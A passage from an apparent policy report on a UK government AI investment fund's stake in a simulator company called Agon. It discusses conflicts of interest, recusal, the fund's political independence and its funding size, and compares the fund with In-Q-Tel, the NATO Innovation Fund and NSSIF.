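- Officials who evaluate Agon's simulator should not report to anyone responsible for the two funds.
- Every tender that Agon enters should disclose the state's shareholding to the other bidders.
- If somebody tries to buy Agon, the funds should give the screening team facts about the company but no recommendation on the sale.

Recusal resolves the conflict of interest for an official with private shares in Agon, because that official can step aside. But the whole government can't step aside from a decision about its own investment.

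### Is the fund politically independent?

Critics have also questioned personal connections at Sovereign AI, whose managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is a venture capitalist and the daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) responds that more than 60 people competed for the post in five stages over three months, and that ministers had no role because it was a civil service appointment. It adds that Ashman steps aside from decisions that might affect her own interests, under arrangements agreed with the department's most senior civil servant.

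That is a good answer to the suggestion that ministers chose her. It is harder for outsiders to check how well the recusals work.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has asked whether recusal is always enough. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, it objected to Matt Clifford staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic, and asked whether any conflict would be serious enough to require a change of job. The letter did not concern Sovereign AI, but the same question applies to Sovereign AI's chair, James Wise, whose firm invests in the same market.

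The fund is independent of individual ministers, but political change has still affected it. In July, three months after the fund opened, the new prime minister broke up the department that had created it. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported pressure on the new government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI. The fund survived and got more money in October. But a company like Agon may take ten years to succeed, and several governments could change the fund's purpose in that time.

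Travers Smith called Sovereign AI's £500 million modest and compared it with the EU's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which is meant to invest at least €100 million at a time. Sovereign AI answers such criticism by saying it wants to concentrate on a few areas where Britain is already strong and draw in private money, rather than outspend larger economies. This approach makes sense for a first investment in Agon. It would be less convincing if Agon later needed £300 million and the best offer came from a European fund that wanted the company's research done in Berlin.

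### In-Q-Tel and the NATO Innovation Fund

The US and NATO have tried other ways of investing in security start-ups.

| | In-Q-Tel | NATO Innovation Fund | NSSIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Mostly from American intelligence agencies | €1 billion from allied governments | £220 million committed to private funds by June 2023, plus direct investments |
| **What it gets** | Usually shares, and paid work to adapt the product for an agency | Shares in companies and in private funds | Shares, and paid development with security users |
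| **Results** | Several products in government use | Companies and funds backed, but little on military use | £92 million invested in 217 companies through funds by June 2023 |

The most useful investment figures come from NSSIF. Private investors put in £718 million alongside its £92 million, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, or almost £8 of private money for every public £1. The average public investment was about £424,000 per company. The figures do not show how much of the £718 million investors would have invested anyway. They cover investments made through private funds, so they are of little use in judging direct deals like the one with Agon.

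The NATO Innovation Fund began with 22 member states, including Britain. Its size lets it support companies that a single small country could not, but no member can use it to keep a technology at home. The fund invests in private funds as well as companies, and it announced that its early choices included Space Forge, a British company that wants to make semiconductor materials in orbit. Klaus Hommels, the Lakestar founder who sits on Agon's board, received a senior appointment at the fund in 2023. Like Britain, the fund relies on investors with interests in the same market. It said at the time of Hommels's appointment that this would not change how Lakestar invested.

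In-Q-Tel, which the CIA helped set up in 1999, is the closest model for NSSIF. It is a private non-profit company, so it can move faster than a government agency and pay staff differently, but it has had conflicts of interest. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded.

In-Q-Tel's best-known success was Keyhole, a start-up whose software let people zoom in on a three-dimensional globe made from satellite pictures. In-Q-Tel invested in 2003, and American forces were soon using the software in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned its product into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel received Google shares in the deal and later sold them for about $2.2 million. That was a tiny sum for an intelligence budget, but the government had already got a tool it needed.

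In-Q-Tel's small stake did not keep Keyhole independent, but this did not matter because the buyer was also American. Agon's buyer might well be foreign, so to benefit in the same way, British forces would need to be using the simulator before the sale, under a licence that the new owner could not cancel.
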